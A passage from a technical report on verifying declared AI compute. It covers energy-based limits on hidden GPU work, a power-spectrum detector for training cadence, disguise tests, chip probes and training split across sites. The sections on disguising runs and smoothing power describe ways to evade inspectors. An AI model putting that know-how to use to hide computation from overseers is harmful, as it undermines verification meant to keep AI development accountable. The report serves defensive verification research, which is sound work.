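| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The worst case occurs when declared work takes 42% of the chip's time, the point where the two caps meet. The chip then does 131 trillion declared operations per second, which use between 144 and 287 watts. With overhead, the total without hidden computing could be anywhere from 204 to 388 watts. The 184-watt difference could power 361 trillion hidden operations per second at 0.51 pJ each, and the remaining 58% of the chip's time has room for 362 trillion. Both are 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity, which is possible because the hidden operations are 8-bit and run twice as fast.

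The energy reading is most useful when the operator says a chip is idle. In that case, the meter reduces the most hidden work that could go undetected from 2.00 to 0.26 times the chip's capacity. Above 42% declared use, the meter adds nothing, because the time cap already sets a lower limit.

Real AI work makes it hard to get beyond that point. At EPRI's utilization of 30 to 40%, the formula would count a chip that trained around the clock as only about a third used, and the rest of its time as unused.

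A more precise meter would hardly help. Removing the allowance for meter error lowers the worst case only from 1.16 to 1.13, because most of the uncertainty is about how much energy the declared work uses.

The true worst case may be well below 1.16. That figure assumes that declared work, overhead and hidden work all use their minimum energy at the same time, which the team doesn't claim is possible. It also relies on Nvidia's published speeds. With the speeds that the team's own programs reached, the result would be 0.91. In a test on a real chip, hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity passed the energy check, so the true worst case is at least 0.41.

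These caps use only the total energy over a period. The timing of the power swings can help show what kind of work ran. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests this with a probe on a single chip.

### What would lower the limit

The table shows how the worst case falls as the verifier learns more. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier adds | Input that changes | Worst case | Condition |
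|---|---|---|---|
| Declared format confirmed | starting point | 1.16 | Declared work really ran in that format |
| Declared work re-run | Cost uncertainty: 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | Clock speed and data location known; verifier's chips closely match the operator's |
| Floor on the cost of useful work | Hidden operation: 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | Hidden work costs at least as much as the tested model pieces |
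| Narrower idle band | Overhead range: 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 | Chip in use throughout the period |

The verifier re-runs the declared work on its own chips, with the same data, and measures the energy used. Who should do this, and how, is a question for the audit of the company's records. The remaining 0.05 pJ is an assumed allowance for differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2 to 3% of the first, but the team didn't test other chip generations, firmware or cooling. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, the worst case would be about 0.54.

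The clock speed condition is harder to meet. If the verifier can't tell how fast the operator's chip ran, the energy used by the declared work remains uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, and the worst case stays near 1. Re-running the work would then add almost nothing to what the verifier learns from confirming its format.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could report it in a form the verifier can authenticate, the facility could lock all clocks at an agreed speed, or an antenna beside the rack could detect it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. They consider none of these ready to deploy, so a verifier can't yet rely on the 0.34 or on the lower figures that depend on it.

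Multiplying zeros takes 0.51 pJ per operation but produces nothing useful, so the team also measured part of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, converted mostly to 8-bit numbers and processing real text. Two versions used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation. At 2.54 pJ, the same unexplained energy could power only a fifth as many hidden operations.

This step lowers the limit more than any other except the first, but it relies on measurements of two pieces of one small model. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful computing uses at least 2.53 pJ, so a verifier would have to justify that minimum separately for other kinds of work. The model was also already trained, so the measurements don't directly give the energy a hidden training run would use.

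The lowest overhead reading came from a chip on which no program had started. A chip that computes throughout the period always has a program and its data loaded, so the verifier can exclude readings taken without them. This narrows the overhead range by about a quarter.

On its own, this step lowers the worst case only from 1.16 to 1.12. It matters more once the other uncertainties are small, but overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining limit of 0.059. A trusted measurement of the overhead itself would halve the limit again, to 0.030.

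A verifier could also assume that hidden training would use a 16-bit format, because training a frontier model in 8-bit whole numbers is not practical. This assumption alone lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66, and also re-running the declared work lowers it to 0.23. The assumption is weaker for an H100, which can also train in its faster 8-bit format for decimal numbers. If hidden training used that format, the time cap would go back to its higher value.

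### Why the result doesn't scale up to a fleet

All the measurements come from one chip model, the A100, in one computing cluster, with one version of Nvidia's software. *Characterizing GPU Energy Usage in Exascale-Ready Portable Science Applications* (2025) found that the H100 was about 1.5 times as energy-efficient as the A100 on scientific programs. The H100 also has a wider range of clock speeds, up to 1,980 MHz according to *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). The A100s ran at 1,335 to 1,410 MHz when Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy use of declared work. A verifier would have to repeat the measurements for every type of chip in a fleet.

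Chips of the same type also vary in speed and power use. *PRISM* (2025) compared more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in production clusters and found that the time they took for the same matrix operation varied by 1.6 to 14%. Clock speeds among the A100s differed by 500 MHz, which corresponded to a 140-watt difference in power. That is more than three times the overhead range in the calculation, so the close agreement among four A100s in one cluster may not hold across a fleet.

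The energy readings came from the chip's own counter, not an independent meter. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, and the 5% allowance comes from much older chips. *PowerSensor3* (2025) cites tests of more than 70 GPUs that found significant errors in Nvidia's built-in power readings. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which energy calculated from such readings differed from an external meter's reading by as much as 73%.

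An external meter also measures the energy used by cooling, ordinary processors and other equipment, and Baker and colleagues point out that subtracting an estimate of that energy adds error. If this added 20 watts of uncertainty per chip, the lowest limit in the table would rise from 0.059 to 0.084. Baker and colleagues think keeping errors small might require a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

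Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the limit to a whole facility, and they call an exact multi-chip limit an open question. Each chip has its own free time, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among chips and number formats. The amount of hidden work a shared meter could miss depends on that division.

A verifier should therefore not multiply either 1.16 or 0.059 by the number of chips in a fleet. The 5.9% figure was calculated for a single A100 under conditions that nobody can yet meet, and no one has measured the corresponding figure for a data center. For Google DeepMind's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, 5.9% would equal about 93,000 H100s. This is slightly below the 100,000 H100s that trained Grok 3, but it doesn't show that an energy record could rule out a run of that size.

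## Can a fast power meter tell training from serving?

In simulations, a fast power meter can tell training from serving. A detector that follows the one-second rhythm of training recognized at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings at a facility's power input. The detector avoids the main weakness of energy totals, because the verifier doesn't need to know how much energy each operation uses. But nobody has tried it on a real facility. Other kinds of computing can produce the same rhythm, and equipment that operators install to protect the grid can flatten it.

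### Why training has a rhythm

The detector looks for the iteration cadence, the alternation between computing and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson and colleagues) simulates iterations in which computing takes 55 to 80% of the time and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. The cycle repeats at 0.5 to 1.5 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The paper's model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025).

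A verifier can look for this cycle by computing the spectrum of the meter readings, which shows how much of the fluctuation occurs at each frequency. A training run produces a narrow peak, called a line, at the frequency of this cycle. Serving software adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so the power fluctuations from serving spread over a wide range of frequencies.

The line in the power spectrum shifts in frequency when the training run's speed changes. Every iteration has to wait for the slowest chip, so a single overheating GPU or congested network link slows the whole run. Such faults can cut a run's speed by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours.

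### How the detector follows the line

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed their method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. For five minutes of readings, it works as follows:

1. Cut the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the one before.
2. Compute the spectrum of each frame and divide the range from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz into 23 narrow bins.
3. Give each bin a contrast, which is the natural logarithm of its power divided by the median power in that frame. A bin with 20 times the median power has a contrast of 3.
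4. Find the best path through the frames, with one bin in each. The path gains the contrast of every bin it passes through and loses one point for every bin it moves sideways.

*score = (sum of contrasts − number of bins moved) ÷ number of frames*

A line that stays in one bin with a contrast of 3 scores 3.0. If it moves by one bin between each frame and the next, it scores (36 × 3 − 35) ÷ 36, or about 2.0. Both scores are well above the alarm threshold of about 0.91, which the team set so that 1% of simulated records without the large run would exceed it. In a record of serving, the best path can only link random peaks, and the team's example scored 0.73. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths without trying them all.

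The penalty for moving separates a real line from noise, since a cadence that drifts because of a hot GPU usually moves a little at a time, while the highest peak in a serving record jumps from frame to frame.

### Why a fixed-frequency test fails

A simpler test would average the spectrum over the full five minutes and look for one sharp peak. Kimpson and colleagues tried this with 51-second segments, which can distinguish frequencies about 0.02 Hz apart. That precision helps when the cadence is steady, but if the cadence wanders by 0.1 Hz, the line's power spreads over several frequency bins and no single peak stands out.

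The simulated facility gave 90% of its peak power to one large job, either a training run or a serving job. Eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The team generated 200 five-minute records for each type of large job and set every test to a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The fixed-frequency test found 98% of the runs when the cadence was steady, 59% when it typically wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. The path-following detector found every run at drifts up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, which is more drift than faulty hardware would normally cause. A second classical test found no more than 3% at any level of drift because it requires an almost perfectly regular wave, and even a healthy run's iterations differ slightly in length.

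The team also built an idealized test that uses the exact average spectra of both kinds of simulated record. It found every run, so a better detector could gain at most four percentage points on this data. It is harder to determine how closely the simulated data resemble a real facility.

### What the meter has to do

The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% with frequent readings that each averaged a full second. If a training iteration lasts one second, a one-second average always covers one full cycle of high and low power, so every reading is the same.

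Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out fast changes before sampling. Without a filter, cadences above 1 Hz appear at a false, lower frequency, where the detector still finds them. Many meters do filter, and one with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Utility billing meters are far too slow for this detector. A 15-minute reading averages over about 900 training iterations, and that interval is 1,800 times longer than the detector's maximum.

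Grid operators have faster equipment, which the next table compares with the other sensors. The figures for the grid devices come from *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab.

| Device | Readings | Would a one-second rhythm show? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One every 15 minutes | No |
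| Grid control system | One every 1 to 5 seconds | No |
| Meter that the detector needs | At least 2 a second | Yes |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 to 120 a second | Yes |
| Waveform recorder | Hundreds to tens of thousands a second | Yes, if it records continuously |
| Current probe on one chip | 200,000 to 10 million a second | Yes, but only for that chip |

Utilities install phasor measurement units at substations to track voltage and current. In a simulation by Chatterjee and colleagues, one measured a 1 Hz oscillation as accurately as a waveform recorder did. A verifier might therefore be able to use existing equipment, if the utility has a unit on the line that feeds the data center and shares the data.

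These units become unreliable at higher frequencies. In October 2024, one in Texas showed a cryptocurrency mine's load oscillating by 25 MW about 7.5 times a second. A faster recorder at the same place showed that the load was really oscillating by 50 MW about 23 times a second. The unit reported only 30 times a second, too slowly to follow the oscillation.

Waveform recorders don't have this problem, but utilities mostly set them to start when a fault occurs, so a training run usually wouldn't trigger them. Continuous recording produces a lot of data, about 3.9 terabytes a day when the utility Dominion Energy tried it at 66 substations. To avoid transmitting that much data, a verifier could analyze the readings on site and send only the scores.

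### Why synchronized chips stand out

A large facility runs many other jobs at the same time, and the same meter picks up their power fluctuations. The fluctuations from these other jobs mostly cancel out, while those from a training run add up.

Suppose there are *N* chips, and at any moment the power of each differs from its average by a typical amount *a*. The total then differs from its own average by the sum of the *N* differences. Squaring this sum gives two groups of terms:

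*(total difference)² = sum of the N squares + sum of the products of different chips*

If the chips work independently, each product is negative as often as positive, so the products average to zero. Only the squares remain, and they add up to *N × a²*. The typical difference in the total is the square root of that:

*independent chips: a × √N*

If all the chips rise and fall together, every product equals *a²* as well. There are *N × (N − 1)* of them, so the whole sum is *N² × a²*:

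*synchronized chips: a × N*

If 100,000 chips each vary by 150 watts, their total power draw varies by 15 MW if they are synchronized and by about 47 kW if they vary independently. The synchronized swing is 316 times as large, and this ratio grows with the number of chips.

*Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) reports simulations in which the total fluctuated by 0.42 to 0.45 times √N when jobs ran independently, close to the predicted 0.48. But jobs behind a shared power cap influenced each other. Depending on how the cap worked, either they synchronized or their fluctuations canceled out more than those of independent jobs.

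The height of the line also gives a minimum size for the run, because a chip's power draw can't swing by more than its full power. If each H100 with its share of the server draws at most 1,270 watts, a 30 MW swing needs at least 23,600 of them working together. A maximum size is harder to find, since a larger run with shallower swings would look the same. A verifier would need energy totals for that, which give only a rough estimate.

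### How small a share the detector can find

Kimpson and colleagues lowered the main run's share of the load in steps from 90% to 20%, and the detector found every run at every share. They didn't test shares below 20%. At 20%, the rest of the load was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs with their own rhythms, so the result doesn't show that the detector would find a run mixed with four times as much serving.

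The square-root argument suggests that a fast power meter might tell training from serving. In a hall of 100,000 chips, the power draw of a training run on 5% of them would swing about 16 times as much as that of the rest, if the other chips fluctuated independently. The simulated serving was also noisier than real serving would be, because the team modeled it as a single system instead of many separate ones whose fluctuations partly cancel. But the square-root formula leaves out a real site's cooling equipment, other synchronized jobs and power controllers.

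Some realistic cases fall below the tested range. A 150 MW run would be 12.5% of the load at a 1.2 GW campus, and a 400 MW run would have been about 8% of the average power of all Google's data centers in 2025. A verifier should therefore meter each building or large feeder instead of the whole campus at its gate. In a 300 MW building, the 150 MW run would be half of the metered load, well inside the tested range.

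### Detection of disguised runs

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might disguise a run, at 46 settings in all. At 43 of these settings, the detector still found at least 95% of the five-minute windows. The strongest disguise hid 73% of the windows.

But a run lasts for weeks, so a verifier can combine many windows instead of judging each one separately. The team compared each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated honest windows and assigned the window a number based on its rank. A window whose score is in the top 1% gets 5 or more, one at the top 25% mark gets 1, and an ordinary window gets less than 1. The verifier multiplies these numbers together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the windows are independent, an honest facility has at most a 0.1% chance of triggering the alarm, however long the verifier watches. In simulation, 3 of 2,000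 honest days triggered it.

This test caught 44% of the runs with the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching longer wouldn't catch all the others, because the product didn't tend to grow for 25 of the 200 runs. A second disguise hid 55% of the windows, but the test caught every run that used it within six hours.

Disguising training also took much more computing. In an experiment on one A100, the strongest disguise needed 93% more computing to train a model equally well, or 81% more after the team tuned the training settings. The other disguise needed 267% more. With 93% more computing, a 90-day run at 400 MW would take 174 days at the same power and use 1.67 TWh instead of 0.86 TWh. But the model had only 30 million parameters, and nobody knows whether a frontier model would need as much extra computing, or whether an operator could find a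 disguise that needs less and that the team didn't test.

### Innocent loads and simulated data

The detector finds any regular rhythm in a certain range, whatever causes it. To measure this problem, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including a scientific program that alternates between heavy and light work, user requests that arrive in regular pulses, and a power controller that cycles. Three more elaborate detection rules flagged all five as training in at least 97% of cases.

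The team's measurements of a real A100 show a power fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, which comes from the chip's own power controller. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers of separate chips aren't synchronized and their combined fluctuation grows only as the square root of the number of chips. Batch serving could be a bigger problem for a cloud company, because it can repeat the same computation and data transfers at regular intervals and look much like training.

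A better algorithm can't solve this, because no test of the power readings can distinguish two loads that draw power in the same pattern. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of lines with known harmless sources at each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, though inspectors would need access to the equipment to compile it. Many operators will also have permission to fine-tune models or train small ones, and these jobs produce real lines. An alarm would therefore be a reason to ask what was running at that hour, not proof of a violation.

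The largest weakness is that the records come from a computer model. Ko and Zhu based the training part on published measurements, but they couldn't test it precisely, since companies keep facility-scale readings secret. They designed the serving part themselves, and nobody has compared it with measured traces. Measuring one chip can't settle the question, because a single A100 has no other chips to exchange results with, and its power varied by only about 0.4% over an iteration. Recordings such as those in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), which include fine-tuning on four H100s and serving on one, could help check the serving model. The team plans to measure training on many GPUs with an external meter, but doesn't yet have the equipment. Until then, the 96% is a prediction, and a verifier would have to reset the alarm threshold for each facility, using records known to contain no training.

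### Equipment that smooths the power

According to Ko and Zhu's simulations, the repeated power swings that the verifier is looking for can cause severe oscillations in the grid if they occur at a frequency at which the grid itself tends to swing. Several utilities and grid operators have therefore proposed limits. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the American Transmission Company would keep repeated swings below 25 MW over any period shorter than five seconds, and that ERCOT would allow 10 MW.

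A large training run would exceed both limits. If a 150 MW site has 125 MW of computing equipment whose power drops by 30% in every iteration, its load swings by about 38 MW. To meet ERCOT's limit, the operator would have to remove almost three quarters of that swing. In the team's simulations, removing half of the signal around the cadence hardly affected detection, but removing 90% or more near the middle of the frequency range reduced detection to 45–63%.

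Operators can smooth the load in several ways, all with legitimate purposes. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) notes that NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, lists changes to software, power smoothing on the GPU and energy storage in the rack. How long a store can absorb a swing depends on its size:

*time = stored energy ÷ size of the swing*

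A device that stores 100 kilojoules of usable energy can absorb a 50 kW swing for two seconds. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that capacitors in a rack cover milliseconds to seconds, a range that includes the length of a training iteration. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a rack power supply that turned a sudden 80% drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Neither device stores enough energy to hide the difference between day and night, so that evidence would remain in the daily curve.

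Kimpson and colleagues would then measure the load on the chips' side of the store, where the rhythm is still visible, by moving the meter or adding another. A meter on the store itself would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the iterations. Either approach is practical when one large store serves a whole building. If the stores are inside the racks, the meters have to go there too. At the 150 MW Meta site, the verifier would then have to meter about 2,300 GPU racks instead of 60 switchboards.

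The verifier wouldn't need to meter every rack. If a run used a tenth of the racks and the operator couldn't choose which ones the verifier metered, a random sample of 44 racks would include at least one of the run's racks 99% of the time. Racks whose power rises and falls at the same moments are probably working on the same job, so the verifier could also use the sample to estimate the job's size. Nobody has tested this approach.

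Software smoothing is harder to deal with because the chips themselves draw extra power during the pauses. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's version completely removed the power pulses from training on a cluster spanning a region. But in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the detector still found every run when power was raised during the pauses, so it isn't clear what it would find at Meta. A single setting turns Meta's smoother on, so a verifier could ask for a test period with it off, if the utility allowed the power swings.

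### Sensors next to the chip

A probe on a chip's power cable avoids the smoothing equipment further up and records much more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the cable of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second, covering 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

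Training was easiest to recognize when the chip was updating the model's parameters, which never happens in serving. The chip draws less power during an update than while it computes, because it spends most of the update moving data in memory. The sampling rate mattered little, as accuracy was still 95% with about 38,000 samples a second instead of ten million.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and 48 to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the parameter update raised the fourth to at least 98%. One limitation is that their serving recordings show the chip only reading prompts, while a chatbot also writes answers.

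Kimpson used the same type of chip but built his check from recordings of declared work alone, without examples of training. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and writing answers, and the check flagged anything that looked different. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate day of recordings, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden within serving, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

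That false-alarm rate is uncertain because the chip was active for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The data are compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour during serving. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips, so a verifier would have to combine results from many chips before sending inspectors.

The method depends on the quality of the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the check raised an alarm during almost all of the idle time, which a verifier would notice at once. But if the recordings included some training, the check could miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and occasionally run known training to see whether the check still catches it. They would also have to record on several days, since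 the check flagged 29% of the same work on other days when its reference was a short recording from one day.

Each study used a single GPU, and Kimpson used a single model with 168 million parameters. Even within this small sample, classifiers transferred poorly to new conditions. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to his recordings, one labeled all the prompt reading as training, and the other missed one of the hidden training runs completely.

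Probes also require physical access to the servers and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, probably continuous on-site monitoring. An alarm in Kimpson's check means only that the chip did something not on the list of declared work, and ordinary non-AI programs kept the check in alarm 99.8% of the time. Cloud customers run whatever programs they like, so the check would suit only halls where the operator has committed to a short, fixed list of work.

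## What changes when one run is spread over several data centers?

Each site's meter records only part of the run. A 1 GW run divided equally over five sites draws 200 MW at each, which is two thirds of a 300 MW site's power or a fifth of a 1 GW site's. In simulations, the detector that follows the one-second rhythm of training found every run that used a similar share of a site's power. Recognizing that the five loads are one run is harder, and depends on how often the sites exchange results.

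### Why companies train across sites

Google and Microsoft openly describe this kind of training. Thomas Kurian, who heads Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Google had trained Gemini Ultra across multiple sites and multiple clusters within those sites. Google's *Gemini 2.5*, the technical report on a later family of models, describes synchronous training on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in multiple data centers. These data centers may not be far apart, since Google's largest AI data centers are close together in two regions, Ohio and Iowa/Nebraska, according to the newsletter SemiAnalysis.

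Microsoft is linking sites over longer distances. In *Infinite scale* (2025), it announced a data center near Atlanta connected to one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away according to GeekWire. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job." His description of the sites' purpose doesn't prove that a particular run used both.

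The main reason to spread a run over several data centers is that one site may not have enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, who said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work." Grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests for connections of 200 MW or more. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a growth rate of about 2.3 times a year. EPRI forecasts that the power used by the largest runs will grow about as fast or faster, so runs may outgrow even the largest sites.

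Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus when they can get it. Long network links between sites add points of failure, and building in several states means dealing with several sets of permits. But a company that splits a run may have lacked enough power at one site, so a verifier can't treat the split alone as a sign of concealment.

### Keeping every site in step

The conventional method keeps an identical copy of the model at every site and repeats four steps:

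1. Divide the next batch of data among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity.
2. At each site, calculate how the parameters should change to reduce the errors on that site's data. This result is called the gradient.
3. Send the gradients between the sites and combine them.
4. Apply the same combined change to every copy.

No site can start the next batch until it has the combined gradient, so the slowest site sets the pace.

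Epoch AI calculated whether a 10 GW run could be spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and needs about 1.8 million updates, so the sites must complete one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second of that for the sites to exchange data. Even if computing stopped during each exchange, the run would take at most 5% longer.

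Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the network's 4,800 km of fiber, so distance uses up little of the quarter second. Sending the gradients takes most of the quarter second and requires a connection of 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) per second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. The network would still cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers.

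This 10 GW run exists only as a calculation, but Nvidia has tested a similar method by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

### Exchanging updates rarely

Sites can also train separately for a while and combine their results only now and then. Google researchers developed a method of this kind called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each site starts from the same parameters, trains its own copy on different data for a fixed number of iterations, and then reports how far its parameters have moved:

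*combined change = average over the sites of (parameters now − parameters at the last exchange)*

The sites use this average to update the shared model, then continue from the new version.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method in which groups of chips don't need to wait for each other. The method divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per iteration, so each fragment is updated every 24 iterations. A central program waits briefly, combines whatever has arrived and sends the result back. The chips continue training in the meantime, and if one group fails, the others keep going.

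The table compares this method with conventional training. The benchmark scores come from 5-billion-parameter models that the team trained without simulated failures. The last two rows come from simulations. In the third row, each of 1.2 million chips fails about once a year, which interrupts the cluster more than once a minute.

| Measure | Exchange every iteration | Exchange rarely |
|---|---|---|
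| Average score on text benchmarks | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Average score on image benchmarks | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Chip time spent on useful training | 58% | 88% |
| Data rate needed across eight data centers | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second |

At this size, infrequent exchanges between data centers reduce the model's quality by almost nothing. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found the same for models with up to 9 billion parameters. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post announcing the work, that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), which ordinary connections between data centers can provide.

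When the chips differ in speed, training without waiting for the slower groups can make the model worse. On a mixture of two TPU generations, a model scored 54.4 on text when every group waited for the slowest, 51.4 when none waited, and 55.3 with a short wait.

Frontier models are much larger than any of these. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters at a time, 24 times as many as the model Google trained across four regions. Google's team expects its method to compare better with conventional training as models grow, but has not published tests at that size.

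The method also lets a company change the number of chips during a run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues added groups of chips for part of each simulated day, as a company might when fewer users are awake. With up to four times the usual number of chips, training took 62% of the normal time, compared with 80% for conventional training on the same schedule. A verifier therefore can't assume that a run uses the same chips or draws the same power from hour to hour.

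### The share at each site

Dividing a run among sites doesn't change its share of the company's total electricity use. It does change the share at each meter:

*share at one site = power of the run ÷ (number of sites × power of one site)*

The next table applies this to a 1 GW run over equal sites.

| Sites used | Power of the run at each | Share of a 300 MW site | Share of a 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
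| 1 | 1,000 MW | does not fit | 100% |
| 5 | 200 MW | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 100 MW | 33% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 MW | 17% | 5% |

The smallest share that Kimpson and colleagues simulated was 20%. If the run is split across five sites, its share is well within the tested range at a 300 MW site and exactly 20% at a 1 GW site.

Google's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, is an example of the smaller size. SemiAnalysis estimated that its western part alone had close to 300 MW of computing capacity. At a 1 GW campus, metering each building separately would raise the run's share, as it would for a run at a single site.

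A current run reaches the edge of detectability with fewer sites. At the central estimate of 400 MW, a run split evenly between two 1 GW sites would use 20% of each site's power. Splitting it across six or seven 300 MW sites would give about the same share.

### What remains visible

Four kinds of evidence could survive the split. Only the first has been simulated, and only at a single facility.

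| Evidence | Sites in step | Sites that exchange rarely | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site's own rhythm | Yes | Yes, at its own pace | In simulation, for one site in step |
| A rhythm common to all sites | Yes | Probably not | No, inference |
| Traffic between sites | Very heavy | Much lighter | Training methods tested, detection not |
| Chips in use at every site | Yes | Yes | No, inference |

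In the rare-exchange method, each group of chips still runs a smaller version of a conventional training job, exchanging data within the group at every iteration. The group's power use should therefore rise and fall like that of any other run. However, Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate this method, and one site could contain several groups whose power use follows separate, weaker rhythms.

The rhythm may also be slower than the one Kimpson and colleagues looked for. Epoch AI's 10 GW run completes an update every 4.8 seconds, or about 0.2 Hz, while their detector searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. They note that the verifier can search lower frequencies by using longer frames. An 80-second frame would contain about as many cycles of this slow rhythm as a 16-second frame does of a one-second rhythm. Collecting 36 half-overlapping frames would then take about 25 minutes instead of five, which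 hardly matters for a run that lasts months.

**A common rhythm.** Sites in step should slow down and speed up together, and separate runs shouldn't. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, the length of an iteration varies randomly by about 10%. Two separate runs with the same average pace would then drift apart by a typical amount of:

*drift in cycles = 0.1 × √(2 × number of iterations)*

Two unsynchronized sites are about half a cycle apart after 13 iterations, and about 2.4 cycles apart after five minutes at one iteration a second. Two sites working on the same synchronized run can't drift apart like this, because each waits for the other.

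The verifier could also add the sites' readings together. If 167 MW of each site's 200 MW goes to computing equipment, a 30% drop during the exchange is a 50 MW swing. Suppose that unrelated work at each site causes fluctuations of about 10 MW in the same frequency range, so the swing is five times as large as the fluctuations. Across five sites, the swings add up to 250 MW, while the fluctuations add up to only about 22 MW if they are independent, so the ratio rises to 11. This calculation assumes that the run's power dips at the same time everywhere. A company could also make the dips shallower by overlapping the exchange with computing.

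Interruptions should also coincide. When a chip fails in a conventional run, the whole system stops or reorganizes, so power at all five sites should fall within seconds. One shared dip could be a coincidence or a grid problem, but dozens over a week would be hard to explain without a shared job. If the sites rarely exchange results, a failure at one doesn't stop the others, and this evidence disappears.

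Synchronizing a training run across distant sites requires a very fast network, and building one leaves records. Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year for a dedicated AI network, according to TechInformed. Dedicated fiber shows that a company could train across its sites, but it can also carry other work.

The volume of traffic is a stronger clue. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 32 trillion bits. If the sites exchange gradients of that size every five seconds, each sends an average of 6.4 terabits per second (Tbps, a thousand Gbps). If each site instead sends the model once every 24 iterations, or two minutes, the average is 0.27 Tbps. That is still at least 50 times the rate in Google's four-region test, but a large cloud company could plausibly move as much data for backups and video.

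Baker and colleagues propose network taps that would intercept the data exchanged between chips and check it against the declared workload. They list designing suitable taps and analyzing the data as unsolved problems.

Compute thresholds apply to the whole run, so the verifier has to add up the computing at all the sites. At about 1,500 watts per H100, each of the run's five 200 MW shares could power about 133,000 chips. Running at 35% of their 16-bit speed for 90 days, those chips would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is below a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, so a verifier who checked each site separately would find no violation, even though the five sites together would have performed about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

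Reinforcement learning weakens the first three kinds of evidence because most of its chips do the same work as chips that serve users. Epoch AI notes that this work is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. A site that did only this work would show no training rhythm and little traffic to other sites, but its chips would still be in use, and the operator would have to declare what they were used for.

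### Does facility size still matter?

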